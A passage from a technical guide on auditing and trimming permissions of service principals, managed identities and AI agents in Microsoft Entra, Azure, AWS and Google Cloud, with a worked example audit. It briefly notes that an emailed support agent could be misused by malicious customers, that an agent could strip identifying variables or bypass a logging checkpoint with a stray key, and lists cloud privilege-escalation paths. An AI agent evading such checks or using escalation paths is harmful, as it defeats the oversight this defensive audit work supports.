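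| Sign-in logs | What the program did with its token | Nothing extra for the built-in copy | Normally 30 days with a P1 or P2 licence, unless exported |
| Azure activity log | Reads, and data-plane operations | Nothing extra for the built-in copy | 90 days, unless exported |

Microsoft collects Graph activity logs only after the customer enables them, so they don't cover earlier activity. Microsoft estimates that the logs take up 15 GiB a month in Azure's log service for a tenant with 1,000 users, and 1,200 GiB for one with 100,000. Mynster's tenant, which he describes as fairly large, produced about 305 GB in one January, at a cost of $847. At the same price per gigabyte, the tenant with 1,000 users would pay a little over $40 a month.

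The Azure activity log doesn't record data-plane operations, such as writing a file to a storage account. The mail counter does this every night, so an auditor who relied on this log would wrongly conclude that the counter never uses its storage role. Storage accounts have separate logs for reading and writing data, which the customer has to turn on and pay for.

The missing reads cause a similar problem when somebody replaces a Contributor role with a custom role that contains only the operations in the activity log. The program may then fail because it can no longer look up the resource it is supposed to change.

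Some tools combine these sources. PermissionAnalyzer, a PowerShell module, compares Entra and Azure role assignments with activity data and generates scripts to remove the unused assignments. It does not run the scripts itself, so that a person can review them first.

### Dormant identities

It's easier to show that a whole identity is unused than to judge its permissions one by one. Microsoft's *Activity reports API overview* says that sign-in logs include both service principals and managed identities. Microsoft also summarizes service principals' sign-in activity, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use the Microsoft Graph to Report Service Principal Sign-In Activity* (2024) shows how to collect that summary with a script.

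An application with no calls in the Graph log may still be in use. Mynster warns that applications used for single sign-on may show little Graph activity even though people sign in to them every day. If an application has neither sign-ins nor Graph calls, he "almost" guarantees that nobody uses it any more. That inference is reasonable over a long period, but his sample script looks back only five days, so it could miss a job that runs weekly.

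An active identity can have permissions it doesn't use. For example, a service principal can sign in every night and not use one of its roles for years. Microsoft's cloud security product, Defender for Cloud, used to measure inactivity by sign-ins. According to Microsoft's *What's new in Defender for Cloud features* (2026), it has checked for unused role assignments instead since February 2026. It also looks back 90 days rather than 45, and doesn't mark an identity as inactive in its first 90 days.

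Sometimes a log query returns nothing because the query failed. EntraDiff's copy of *Access activity logs in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that when Microsoft limits the rate of requests, the admin centre may show no results, and only a network trace reveals the error. Microsoft's report on the use of application credentials has stopped working and returns empty output, according to CoreView's *An admin's guide to building custom Entra ID sign-in reports with PowerShell*. Auditors can guard against this by adding to every query an application that they know is in use. If that application also appears unused, the data is wrong.

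### The job that runs once a year

If a job runs once every T days and the log covers the last w days, the chance that the job is missing from the log is 1 − w/T, provided that w is less than T and the audit date is unrelated to the job's schedule. For a yearly job and a 90-day log, that is 1 − 90/365, or about 75%.

| The job runs | Missing from a 30-day log | Missing from a 90-day log | Missing from a 365-day log |
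|---|---|---|---|
| Every quarter | 67% | 1% | 0% |
| Every year | 92% | 75% | 0% |
| Every two years | 96% | 88% | 50% |

LeastPrivilegedMSGraph's *Invoke-LPMSGraphScan* looks back 30 days by default, and its documentation recommends 90 days for a "comprehensive analysis including seasonal variations". But 90 days covers only one season. Repeating the audit every October doesn't help, because a 90-day log collected then will never include a job that runs only in January.

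Regular trimming makes the problem worse. If a company removes permissions every quarter that went unused in the last 90 days, a job that runs once a year will lose its permission before it runs again. It has a 75% chance of losing the permission at the first audit. If it ran in the 90 days before that audit, it will lose the permission at the second one.

The remedy is to keep a longer record of use. This needn't be expensive, because the auditor can store just each application's distinct call patterns and the date it last made each one, instead of 400 million log entries for a year. Four such quarterly lists cover nearly the whole year.

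A longer record still isn't enough to judge permissions for disaster recovery. The identity that restores a company's backups may not use its permissions for five years, and if they were removed as unused, the company would find out only when it needed them. These permissions are often broad, so they are likely to be near the top of any list of dangerous unused grants. The only sensible evidence that such a permission is needed is a recovery plan that names it and a drill that uses it. If the company has neither, its lack of preparation for a disaster is a more serious problem than an excessive permission.

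### Estimating needs from code and tests

Source code contains the January job even if the job hasn't run yet. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) estimated N directly from the source code of 789 open-source applications on AWS Lambda, a service that runs small functions on demand. Their program found each function's calls to cloud services, looked up the permissions those calls require and subtracted them from the permissions the developer had granted.

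On average, the applications had 418.75 permissions and required 1.55. Wildcard (`*`) grants account for much of that gap, and slightly more than half of the applications had no excess permissions. A less extreme example, probably more typical of a careful team, was a task management application with five functions. They shared six permissions on a database table, although each function needed only one. The function that listed tasks, for example, could also delete them.

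This method has its own problems. N is too large if the code contains old features that nobody uses, and it can be too small if the program chooses its calls while it runs. The researchers also had to combine six kinds of source to work out which permissions each call needs, because AWS's documentation is scattered and often incomplete. And a customer usually can't read the code of a purchased application.

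Developers can also run the program in a test and record what it does. Microsoft's Dev Proxy records an application's calls to Microsoft Graph and lists the permissions those calls didn't need. In Microsoft's example, an application reads only the signed-in user's profile, but its token also gives it full control of SharePoint sites. Developers can test rare tasks, such as a yearly report that runs in January, without waiting for them to come due, but they have to remember to include them.

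### The Permissions Creep Index

Some products express the gap between granted and used permissions as a score. The best known was Microsoft's Permissions Creep Index, which rated each identity from 0 to 100. It was part of Entra Permissions Management, the source of the claim that identities use 1% of their permissions.

Microsoft's *View key statistics and data about your authorization system* describes a score based on two numbers. The first is how many high-risk permissions, such as those to change or delete information, an identity holds but doesn't use. The second is how many resources the identity can reach. The page doesn't give a formula for combining them. A score up to 33 was low, and one in the high 60s or above was high. The usage data covered the last 90 days.

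The score was a reasonable way to decide which identities to look at first, but it didn't show which permissions were unused or whether the identity needed them. The recovery identity would score badly because it has wide access and rarely uses it. A program that deleted data across the company every day could score well because it would be using its permissions. An intruder could even improve an identity's score by using permissions that the real program had left unused.

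Microsoft got the technology by buying CloudKnox in 2021 and released the product in 2022, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025). Microsoft stopped selling the product to most new customers on 1 April 2025. That day, Dadzie (2025) promised in *Important change announcement* that Defender for Cloud would continue to support the index. Microsoft retired the product on 1 November, a month later than planned. On 2 December it announced that it would retire the index too. In February 2026 Defender for Cloud replaced the index with the checks for unused role assignments described above, so companies that had set targets in index points could no longer measure them.

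### Trimming by use or asking the owner

The simplest policy is to remove any permissions the logs show as unused. Its main advantage is speed. In a training example for the retired product, Microsoft's *Putting it all together* finds 36 users with far more permissions than they use and corrects all 36 with the action "Revoke Unused Tasks".

*Identifying & Reducing Permission Explosion in AWS* (Moolrajani, 2023) describes a role for testers at the company Motive that had 763 permissions. Removing those for types of resource that nobody used left 618, and removing the other unused ones left 476. Moolrajani then removed permissions that people had used, but only rarely, which left 286.

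That last step is risky for software. Moolrajani's measure multiplies the share of days on which people used a permission by the share of people who used it, and the company's policy generator drops the permission if the result is below 0.10. A program that runs monthly uses its permission on about three days in 90, which gives 0.03, so it would lose the permission. A tester who loses access can ask for it back, but a program fails, and perhaps nobody notices until somebody misses its output.

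The alternative is to ask each grant's owner to justify it. An owner may know about the January report, or that a project has ended even though its program still runs every night. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) cites earlier research for the premise that no method of deriving policies from logs is completely accurate, so people have to revise the results. Maester's *MT.1079*, an automated test for unused privileged permissions, likewise tells administrators to check for use cases before removing anything.

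Owners are not very reliable either. Some have left the company, and many never knew which permissions each part of the code needs. An owner who gives up a permission gains little and takes the blame if something breaks, so the easy answer is "yes, we need it". Owners can also be overconfident, as the Cequence survey of companies with AI agents suggested.

There is little evidence on how often removing a permission breaks something. Moolrajani reports how many permissions the company removed but not how many it had to restore. The closest research is Sanders and Yue's *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies* (2019), which treats a policy as a prediction of what people will need. They built policies from one period of AWS logs and checked them against the next. They counted a permission as over-privilege if the policy granted it but nobody used it, and as under-privilege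 if the policy denied it but somebody tried to use it.

The logs had 4.7 million entries from 38 users over 16 months. Sanders and Yue scored the policies on a scale where 1 means a policy separated needed from unneeded access perfectly. Policies built from 7 days of logs scored 0.9963, those from 30 days scored 0.9993 and those from 60 days scored 0.9987. The 60-day policies scored slightly lower than the 30-day ones, probably because people's duties had changed. A simpler method that built ordinary roles from the logs scored 0.9269. Trimming Graph permissions by use is closer to this simpler method.

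These scores are encouraging for everyday work, but they don't measure how often a policy would break something. A yearly job contributes almost nothing to a score based on millions of events, however much the company depends on it. The test also counts every denied request equally, whether the request was to open a list or restore a database. An earlier paper, *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services* (Sanders and Yue, 2018), says that such policies are "always imperfect" and have to balance the risk of too much access against the effort of correcting too little access.

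For software, that balance favours using the logs to choose which questions to ask the owners. An auditor might tell the owner that the program hasn't used Reports.Read.All in 90 days, and ask which job uses it and when that job will next run. This is better than asking "Do you still need these 14 permissions?", because an owner can easily say yes to that without checking. If the owner answers "the mailbox report, in January", the auditor can check that. If the owner can't name a job, the permission is a good candidate for removal, especially if it could do serious harm. The logs can also show that an owner is right about the job but wrong about the permission, as with the counter that needs to list groups but not to change them.

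## What does a complete audit look like, from inventory to removal?

Suppose a furniture wholesaler with 400 employees audits its Microsoft tenant for the first time. The company and its figures are invented, but the permissions and controls are real. It has 13 months of exported sign-in logs and 90 days of Graph and Azure activity logs. The audit inventory lists several hundred permission grants, and five identities need a decision first.

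| Identity | Type | Permission | Location of the grant | Who answers for it | Last sign-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent, which summarises support mail | Agent identity | Mail.Read and Mail.Send, for all mailboxes | Its blueprint principal | Head of support | Today |
| Backup application | Ordinary service principal | Sites.FullControl.All | Its own app role assignments | Storage team | Last night |
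| Scheduler, a virtual machine | User-assigned managed identity | Contributor on the production subscription | Azure role assignments | Infrastructure team | Last night |
| Deployment pipeline | Ordinary service principal | Application.ReadWrite.OwnedBy, to change the applications it owns | Its own app role assignments | Development team | Today |
| Import tool from an old project | Ordinary service principal | Directory.ReadWrite.All | Its own app role assignments | Nobody, since its owner left | None in 13 months |

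The support agent inherits both permissions, so a search for grants made directly to it returns nothing. The auditor instead confirms the permissions by checking a token from a test run.

Three details in the inventory's other columns matter. The import tool has a client secret that works until June 2027. A test machine shares the scheduler's identity. The deployment pipeline is an owner of the backup application because it created the app registration in 2023 and nobody removed it as an owner.

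### Five high ratings and an order of work

| Identity | Capability and rating | Reach through other identities | Use in the last 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Copy out: high | None found | Read one mailbox and sent one message a day |
| Backup application | Destroy, copy out: high | None found | Read every site and restored one |
| Scheduler | Destroy, copy out: high | The identities of 30 other machines | Started and stopped two machines |
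| Deployment pipeline | Take control: high, through the backup application | Six applications, including the backup application | Updated the other five |
| Import tool | Take control: high | Owner of the production subscription, through a group | None |

All five grants have a high rating, so the auditor also considers who could misuse each one now, and how soon the company can reduce it without breaking anything, to decide the order of work.

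| Order | Identity | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Import tool | Deactivate it, then delete it |
| 2 | Deployment pipeline | Remove it as an owner of the backup application |
| 3 | Support agent | Limit it to the support mailbox and stop it sending mail |
| 4 | Scheduler | Give the test machine its own identity and replace the Contributor role |
| 5 | Backup application | Keep the grant and protect it better |

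The support agent is the most exposed of the five because anyone can email it. But its fix takes several days, while the first two fixes take minutes and shouldn't break anything. If the agent's fix is delayed by weeks, the head of support should disable the agent until the fix is ready.

The pipeline's permission is riskier than it looks in the inventory. Any of the 12 developers who can change the pipeline's workflow could add a credential to the backup application and read every SharePoint site. They could also stop the backups by deactivating that application. Microsoft's *Deactivate an app registration* lists the pipeline's permission as enough to deactivate an application the pipeline owns. The pipeline keeps the permission because it needs it for the other five applications, which are small websites with no access to company data.

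The import tool has access to the production subscription through a group with nine members. Microsoft recommends at most three owners per subscription, so the auditor adds the group to the review list.

### The dangerous grant that stays

The backup application holds Sites.FullControl.All, which lets it read, change and delete every SharePoint site. This looks like the worst grant in the inventory, and Petri's *Why Over‑Privileged Apps Are One of the Most Dangerous Attack Paths* calls backup applications a common offender because teams often give them broad access that nobody challenges. The auditor therefore asks the storage team for evidence that the application needs this access. In September's recovery drill, the application restored a deleted site with its sharing permissions, which it couldn't have done with read access alone.

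Sites.Selected, with the full-control role on each site, would be narrower, but somebody would have to assign that role on every new site, and any site they forgot would be missing from the backups. A program could make the assignments, but it would need Sites.FullControl.All itself, so the dangerous permission would only move to another program. Microsoft requires that permission for managing applications' access to whole sites because managing access includes being able to grant full control.

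The company keeps the grant but reduces the ways to misuse it. Once the pipeline is no longer an owner, the 12 developers can no longer use it to reach the application. The storage team also replaces the application's certificate and deletes any credential it doesn't recognise, in case somebody has already done so. The auditor records the drill as the reason for the grant and sets a date for the next review.

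### Narrower access for the support agent

The support agent needs only one mailbox, but it runs with no user signed in, so it can't use delegated Mail.Read. Exchange can limit its access, though the method has changed since 2023. The older policies, which Microsoft now calls a legacy feature, restricted a grant made in Entra ID. The newer method, described in Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online*, uses a separate grant in Exchange for chosen mailboxes. This grant adds to any made in Entra ID, so if the tenant-wide Mail.Read stays in place, the agent can still read every mailbox.

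The support agent's blueprint has a second agent, which handles returns. Removing Mail.Read from the blueprint principal would take it from both, so an administrator works in this order:

1. Define a set of mailboxes in Exchange for each agent, containing only the mailbox it needs.
2. Register each agent's service principal in Exchange and give it the role "Application Mail.Read" over its mailbox.
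3. Test each agent against a mailbox it should reach and one it shouldn't.
4. Remove Mail.Read from the blueprint principal.
5. Turn off the inheritance of application permissions on Graph, if the agents need nothing else from it.

The third step can give a misleading result because Exchange's test command ignores permissions from Entra ID. It reports that the agent can't access the finance director's mailbox even while the tenant-wide grant still allows it. A real request from the agent after the fourth step is a better test. The auditor should wait two hours before making it, because Exchange takes between 30 minutes and two hours to apply a change.

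Limiting Mail.Send in the same way wouldn't control whom the agent writes to, so a malicious customer could still try to obtain other customers' messages. The agent only emails a daily summary to the support team, so the developer changes it to write the summary to a SharePoint list instead. The administrator removes Mail.Send once both agents can work without it.

Writing to the list requires the Graph permission Lists.SelectedOperations.Selected, which by itself gives the agent no access. An administrator also has to give the agent the "write" role on that one list, which then stops inheriting its permissions from the site. According to Microsoft, the company can later end the access by either removing the role from the list or revoking the permission in Entra ID. The company should do both, because a role left on the list would presumably work again if somebody restored the permission.

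### A smaller role and a separate identity for the scheduler

Microsoft gives an unneeded Contributor role on a subscription as its example of extra access that increases the damage from a compromise. The scheduler only starts and stops two machines in one resource group. Virtual Machine Contributor on that group is a tempting replacement, but that role can also fetch storage keys. The administrator instead creates a custom role with three operations:

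- `Microsoft.Compute/virtualMachines/read`
- `Microsoft.Compute/virtualMachines/start/action`
- `Microsoft.Compute/virtualMachines/deallocate/action`

The first lets the scheduler look up a machine before starting it. The administrator assigns the role on the resource group, not the subscription.

The test machine gets its own managed identity, so the people who use it can no longer act as the scheduler. Microsoft recommends separate identities for development, acceptance testing and production. Restricting the scheduler's identity to certain resource types wouldn't have stopped the test machine from using it, because the scheduler and the test machine are both virtual machines.

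### Disabling before deleting

An administrator can stop an application or agent in several ways, with different consequences:

| Action | What it stops | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Deactivate the app registration | The application in every tenant | Reactivate it |
| Disable sign-in on the service principal | The application in one tenant | Enable sign-in again |
| Disable an agent identity | One agent | Enable it again |
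| Disable a blueprint | All its agents, and the creation of new ones | Enable it again |
| Delete the app registration | The application in every tenant | Restore it within 30 days |

Deactivation became generally available in February 2026, according to Microsoft's *RM545894*. Only the tenant that owns an application can deactivate it, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Deactivating an Entra ID Application* (2026) explains, so a vendor's customer has to disable sign-in instead. The admin centre now has a button for deactivation, but the article used PowerShell because the admin centre had no such option at the time.

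The wholesaler retires the import tool in five steps:

1. The auditor tells the former owner's manager and the IT help desk what will stop and when. If there were signs of an intruder, the company would disable the application first and ask questions later.
2. An administrator saves the list of owners, removes them so that they can't reactivate the application, and deactivates it. The administrator also adds "disabled" to its name and the date to its notes. Existing tokens keep working until they expire.
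3. For 30 days, somebody checks the sign-in logs for the error AADSTS7000112, which means that a deactivated application tried to sign in. An attempt could come from a forgotten job or from a thief with the secret.
4. If nothing turns up, the administrator saves the record of the Directory.ReadWrite.All grant, then removes the grant and the client secret.
5. After another quarter, the administrator deletes the application.

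A deactivated application keeps its settings, so the company can wait as long as it likes before deleting it. After deletion, the company has only 30 days to restore it. Restoring a deleted registration in the admin centre also restores its service principal and consents, but Microsoft warns that it doesn't restore Conditional Access policies. An administrator who uses the PowerShell command described in Microsoft's *Restore-EntraDeletedApplication* has to restore the service principal separately.

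The scheduler and the support agent can't stop for a month, so the administrator adds the narrow grant first and then removes the broad one. If the scheduler fails, the administrator can restore its Contributor role from the saved record. Deleting the managed identity would be much riskier, because customers can't recover it. Role changes can take several hours to affect a managed identity, so one successful start on the first evening doesn't show that the new role works. The infrastructure team checks the machines every morning until after the month-end run.

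### Baselines, differences and alerts

The auditor saves the corrected inventory as a baseline. At the next audit, the auditor compares the current inventory with the baseline to find grants that have been added or removed. The comparison has to use object IDs, because names can change.

The baseline must also include owners, credentials, group members, inheritance settings and role definitions. It must include grants in Exchange and SharePoint too, because the support agent still reads mail even though it no longer has any mail permission in Entra ID.

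Suppose the comparison three months later shows that an administrator has granted Calendars.Read to the agents' blueprint principal and that the backup application has a new owner. The grant has no effect on the two agents while inheritance is off, but both would get the permission if somebody turned it on. The ownership change is more urgent, and a comparison of grants alone would not have shown it.

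Microsoft Entra Backup and Recovery automates part of this. It saves copies of directory objects and reports how the tenant has changed since a chosen copy. It covers agent identities and blueprints, according to *Backup, difference report, and recovery model in Microsoft Entra Backup and Recovery* (2026). But the standard version keeps only seven days of history. A 30-day version was still in development in September, according to Microsoft's *RM567885* (2026), and even 30 days would be too short for a quarterly comparison.

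The service doesn't restore everything either. Microsoft's list of recoverable properties, which dates from the preview, omits an application's credentials and owners, and the service doesn't restore permissions that users consented to for themselves. Recovering a service principal also restores app role assignments where the service principal is the "target object", which could mean the permissions an application holds or only the roles it offers to others. It's worth testing this on a harmless application before relying on it.

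A quarterly comparison can find a dangerous grant three months late, so the wholesaler also sets alerts. Entra's audit log records a new application permission as "Add app role assignment to service principal", and the Azure activity log records new role assignments. The company sends immediate alerts only for high-rated permissions, new owners and new credentials, and puts the rest in a weekly report. It also sets an alert for the import tool's isDisabled property changing from true to false, which would mean somebody had reactivated the tool. An alert for new agents can't rely on the event's name, because Microsoft logs the creation of an agent identity as "Create service principal".

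The company can also schedule ready-made tests from the free tool Maester. Merill's page on the permission *Sites.Selected* recommends several, including two that check for applications whose permissions give them a path to Global Administrator.

Ratings and decisions need review when Microsoft adds permissions, and Office 365 IT Pros suggests assigning someone to watch for them. Its article notes that AppRegistration.Create appeared in Microsoft's documentation before it was available in the writer's tenant. Documentation therefore gives early warning, while the list on Graph's service principal shows what an administrator can grant today. AppRegistration.Create wouldn't replace the pipeline's current permission, because it only lets software create applications and the pipeline also has to update them.

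### Evidence for auditors and regulators

An outside auditor will want to see why each grant exists and who approved it. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes AI agents that checked the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product in the United States. The agents first ran under service accounts with far more access than any task needed. Access reviews found grants with no justification, because the process assumed that every identity belonged to an employee with defined duties. Nobody had abused the access, but it still counted as a control failure.

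Guda and colleagues argue that a regulated company must show that an agent "could not have exceeded its mandate", and that a log of what it did isn't enough. For the wholesaler's support agent, that evidence could be:

- The reason it reads the support mailbox, with the name of the person who approved it
- Dated exports of the grants on the agent, on its blueprint principal and in Exchange
- The refused request for a mailbox outside its limit
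- The audit log entries for the removal of Mail.Read and Mail.Send
- The date of the next review

For agents that inherit permissions, Microsoft also advises recording why each permission is inheritable and who approved that.

The legal requirements depend on what an agent does. The EU's AI Act requires companies that use high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, to keep automatic logs for at least six months. These duties were postponed and now apply from 2 December 2027. Guda and colleagues also interpret the Act to mean that an agent with access to tools it doesn't need puts its user in breach even before any attack. That is a strict reading. The article they cite requires "appropriate technical and organizational measures", and a regulator might accept less.

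In a 2026 report, FINRA, which oversees US securities brokers, tells firms to consider guardrails on what agents can do and holds firms responsible for decisions that generative AI influences. The main federal guidance on banks' use of models, revised in April 2026, excludes AI agents, so a bank can't use it as a checklist for agents and has to rely on its general risk management.

Lenders must also be able to explain individual refusals, and an inventory of permissions doesn't show why an applicant was refused. The credit deployment had logs of the agents' tool calls, but nobody could reliably match them to applicants. The company had to change every tool so that each call included a case number. The records of this deployment are confidential, so outsiders can't check this account.

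Guda and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a case's log is enough to establish whether the agents followed the company's controls. One assumption is that every tool call passes through a checkpoint that authorises and logs it. An agent with a stray API key could bypass the checkpoint, and the log would still look complete. The proof also assumes that the agents' roles are correct, so an agent whose role is too broad would still pass.

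## How does the audit differ on AWS and Google Cloud?

A company that also runs software on Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Google Cloud still has to find out which identities exist there, what they can do and what they need. The records and some of the vocabulary are different. The most confusing word is "role", which in Azure and Google Cloud means a set of permissions that an administrator gives to an identity, but in AWS means the identity itself.

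| Microsoft | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Service principal | IAM role | Service account |
| Managed identity | IAM role that a resource uses | Service account attached to a resource |
| Role definition | Policy | Role |
| Role assignment | Policy attached to an IAM role | Binding in an allow policy |
| Subscription | Account | Project |
| Management group | Organizational unit | Folder |

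Both clouds call their permission system IAM (identity and access management). A program on AWS "assumes" a role and receives temporary credentials for it. Each role has a trust policy that lists who may assume it, so the auditor has to read that policy as well as the ones that grant the role its permissions. SpecterOps' *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026) warns that a trust policy naming a whole account can in practice cover every identity in it, including identities created after the policy. Some programs use an IAM user with a long-lived access key instead of a role, and the inventory has to include these users too.

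### How AWS decides a request

An Azure identity can do everything that any of its roles allows, except where an occasional deny assignment blocks it. On AWS, an administrator can grant a permission in one policy and cancel it in another, so adding up the grants often overstates what an identity can do.

| Policy type | Attached to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identity policy | A role, user or group | Grants permissions |
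| Resource policy | A resource, such as a storage bucket | Grants named identities access to that resource |
| Permissions boundary | A role or user | Sets a maximum but grants nothing |
| Service control policy (SCP) | The organisation or part of it | Limits the identities in the accounts it covers |
| Resource control policy (RCP) | The organisation or part of it | Limits what anyone can do with those accounts' resources |
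| Session policy | One session of a role | Limits that session only |

According to AWS (2025), every request starts out refused, except those from an account's root user. A "deny" statement in any applicable policy settles the matter, whatever the other policies allow. If there is none and the resource has no policy of its own, the result is an intersection:

```
allowed = identity policies ∩ boundary ∩ SCPs ∩ RCPs ∩ session policy
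```

A missing boundary or session policy imposes no limit. SCPs don't limit the organisation's management account, so a broad role there is more dangerous than the same role elsewhere.

AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives an example in which an administrator, María, lets a colleague called Zhang create user accounts. The same rules would apply to a program's role. Zhang's identity policy includes `iam:*`, which covers every operation in the service that manages identities and policies. María has also set a boundary, so anybody who read only the identity policy would wrongly conclude that Zhang controls the account.

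| Service | Zhang's identity policy | Zhang's boundary | What Zhang can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAM | Everything | A list of operations, with conditions | Only the operations on the list |
| CloudWatch (monitoring) | Five read operations | Everything | The five read operations |
| S3 (file storage) | List one bucket | Nothing | Nothing |

The boundary lets Zhang create users only if each new user gets a boundary that María wrote. It also stops Zhang from editing or removing the boundaries. A tool that reported Zhang as a full administrator because of `iam:*` would be wrong.

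But the boundary leaves Zhang with more power than María may have intended. To help people who can't sign in, Zhang can reset passwords and create access keys for every user except María. If the account had a second administrator, Zhang could create a key for that person and use their permissions. Zhang can also create a user who can read S3, and AWS says María "effectively trusts Zhang with access to Amazon S3". A boundary limits only one identity's own permissions, so the auditor still has to follow the control links from that identity to others.

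Resource policies also complicate the audit because they can grant access that a boundary seems to exclude. One of the users Zhang creates, Nikhil, has no permission to read stored secrets, and Nikhil's boundary doesn't allow it either. If somebody adds Nikhil to the policy of one secret, Nikhil can still read that secret because the boundary doesn't explicitly deny the operation.

For roles, the boundary still applies if the resource policy grants access to the role itself, but not if it grants access to one named session of the role. An auditor therefore can't determine what a program can do by looking at its role alone.

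AWS's IAM Access Analyzer does some of this work. Its internal analysis starts from resources that the auditor selects, such as a bucket of payroll files, and combines all the applicable policies to find which users and roles can reach them. An organisation with more than 70,000 users and roles gets no internal findings, according to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*. A separate external analysis finds resources shared with outsiders. It covers only the region where it is turned on, so a company with buckets in three regions needs three analyzers.

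### Unused permissions on AWS

AWS records when each identity last tried to use each service. It keeps this "last accessed" information for at least 400 days, which is long enough to catch a yearly job. For many services, AWS also records the last use of individual management operations, such as creating or deleting a resource.

The record has several gaps that matter for an audit of software, as AWS explains:

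- It has no operation-level information on data-plane operations. It can't show whether a program with permission to delete files in S3 has ever deleted one.
- At the service level, it counts refused requests as well as successful ones. A service may look used even though the identity never got in.
- It ignores boundaries, SCPs and resource policies when it lists what an identity is allowed to do.
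- It doesn't track `iam:PassRole`, the permission to hand a role to an AWS resource such as a new virtual machine.

The last gap is the most awkward because `iam:PassRole` is one of the main ways to gain more permissions on AWS. The auditor can find out which identities hold it, but can't tell from this data which of them need it. CloudTrail, the log of calls to AWS, can at least show whether an identity creates the kinds of resources that use passed roles.

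Access Analyzer uses last-accessed data to produce findings for unused roles, access keys and passwords and, for identities that are still active, unused services and actions. By default, access counts as unused after 90 days, but the auditor can change this period when creating the analyzer. Security Hub, AWS's security dashboard, includes the same kind of check at no additional cost, but its period is fixed at 90 days. AWS charges for the standalone version per user and role each month. Unused-access findings are the same in every region, so a second analyzer in another region only adds to the bill.

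The analyzer recommends deleting unused roles. For unused permissions, it can write a smaller replacement policy, though AWS's *Resolve IAM Access Analyzer findings* lists three exceptions: users who belong to a group, roles that belong to AWS's single sign-on service, and policies that use the NotAction element, which covers every action except the ones listed. The last exception is unfortunate because such policies are often very broad. As on Azure, a finding shows only that nobody used a permission, so the auditor still has to ask the owner whether it is needed.

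### Inheritance and recommendations on Google Cloud

Google Cloud will be more familiar than AWS to somebody who has audited Azure. An organisation contains folders, folders contain projects, and projects contain resources. An administrator can add a binding at any of these levels, though not every type of resource accepts one. Each binding gives a role to one or more identities, sometimes with a condition, and everything underneath inherits it. As on Azure, assigning a role with fewer permissions at a lower level doesn't reduce the inherited access. A deny policy can block that access, and Google checks deny policies before bindings.

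A service account belongs to one project but can have roles in others, so the bindings in its home project may be a small part of its access. Other identities can also have roles on the service account, and any that have the Service Account Token Creator role can get tokens and act as it. Granting that role on a whole project lets its holder act as every service account there, including any created later.

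Policy Analyzer is Google's tool for searching bindings. An auditor can use it to find which identities can delete files in a particular bucket, or what a service account can access. It can expand groups into their members and include identities that could get access by acting as a service account. The auditor should run the search on the whole organisation, because a search limited to one project leaves out bindings on the folders above it. Policy Analyzer ignores deny policies, so it can overstate access, and it ignores the older access control lists on storage buckets, so it can also understate it.

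The IAM recommender compares the permissions in each role with those the identity used, normally over the last 90 days. It may suggest removing the role or replacing it with a smaller one. A machine learning model tries to predict which unused permissions the identity will need, so the suggested role can keep some of them. That should prevent some breakages, but the model looks for common patterns, so it can't predict what one company's January report will need. The recommender also skips bindings with conditions, so a role with no recommendation may still be too broad.

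### Where AWS and Google keep agents' identities

AgentCore, AWS's platform for running AI agents, keeps agent identities in a directory separate from the list of IAM roles. AWS's *Understanding the agent identity directory* says each account has exactly one such directory. The command `aws bedrock-agentcore-control list-workload-identities` returns each identity's name, its creation date and whether AgentCore or a person created it.

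An agent gets its AWS access from the IAM role it runs under, so the directory doesn't show what the agent can do there. *Exam Room · AI Practitioner*, a blog post, stresses that the newer agent features don't replace IAM. An agent can also use OAuth tokens and API keys for outside services under the same identity, according to AWS's *Understanding workload identities*. The inventory therefore needs a row for each agent that lists its role and outside credentials.

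On 1 December 2026, AWS announced a preview that gives agents and other programs individual identities in IAM. AWS checks a running program against a template and issues it a short-lived credential based on SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software. *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026) reports that one type of credential lasts at most an hour and the other lasts 12 hours by default. The preview works with AgentCore and Amazon's Kubernetes service.

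Better identification of agents doesn't reduce their permissions. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) points out that an agent under a broad role keeps that role's access "whatever label its identity carries". The article was written the day after the announcement, when KBY couldn't yet tell how the new identities would relate to existing roles.

Agents on engineers' laptops usually use the engineer's own access, as they do with Entra ID. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a way to tell the agent's calls from the engineer's in CloudTrail. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex set environment variables that identify their sessions. A program on the laptop can read these variables and pass the information to the company's sign-in system, which adds it to the token, and AWS then records it with each call.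 The method relies on agents leaving the variables in place, which they generally do, so it is useful for tracing a deleted bucket to a particular session but less so against an agent or intruder that removes them.

Google also offers a separate type of identity for agents, called an agent identity, which it introduced as a preview in 2025. An agent on Agent Engine, Google's hosting service for agents, can run under either an agent identity or a service account. A list of service accounts leaves out agent identities, but the auditor can find their permissions by searching the organisation's bindings for identities that begin with `principal://agents`.

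### A catalogue of ways to gain power

Some AWS permissions let an identity gain others. In 2018 the security researcher Spencer Gietzen published 21 permissions and combinations that do this. The fullest list is now pathfinding.cloud, a free catalogue that had 65 such paths when it opened in December 2025. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) divides them into five categories:

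| Category | How the identity gains power | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Escalation | Changes its own permissions | `iam:CreatePolicyVersion` on a policy attached to itself |
| Principal Access | Takes over another identity directly | `iam:CreateAccessKey` for another user |
| New PassRole | Creates a resource and gives it a more powerful role | `iam:PassRole` with `ec2:RunInstances` |
| Existing PassRole | Changes a resource that already has a powerful role | `lambda:UpdateFunctionCode` |
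| Credential Access | Reads a place where somebody may have left credentials | `lambda:ListFunctions` |

The Credential Access category was still empty at launch because the catalogue's author, Seth Art, wasn't sure it belonged with the others. Zhang's power to create keys for other users falls under Principal Access.

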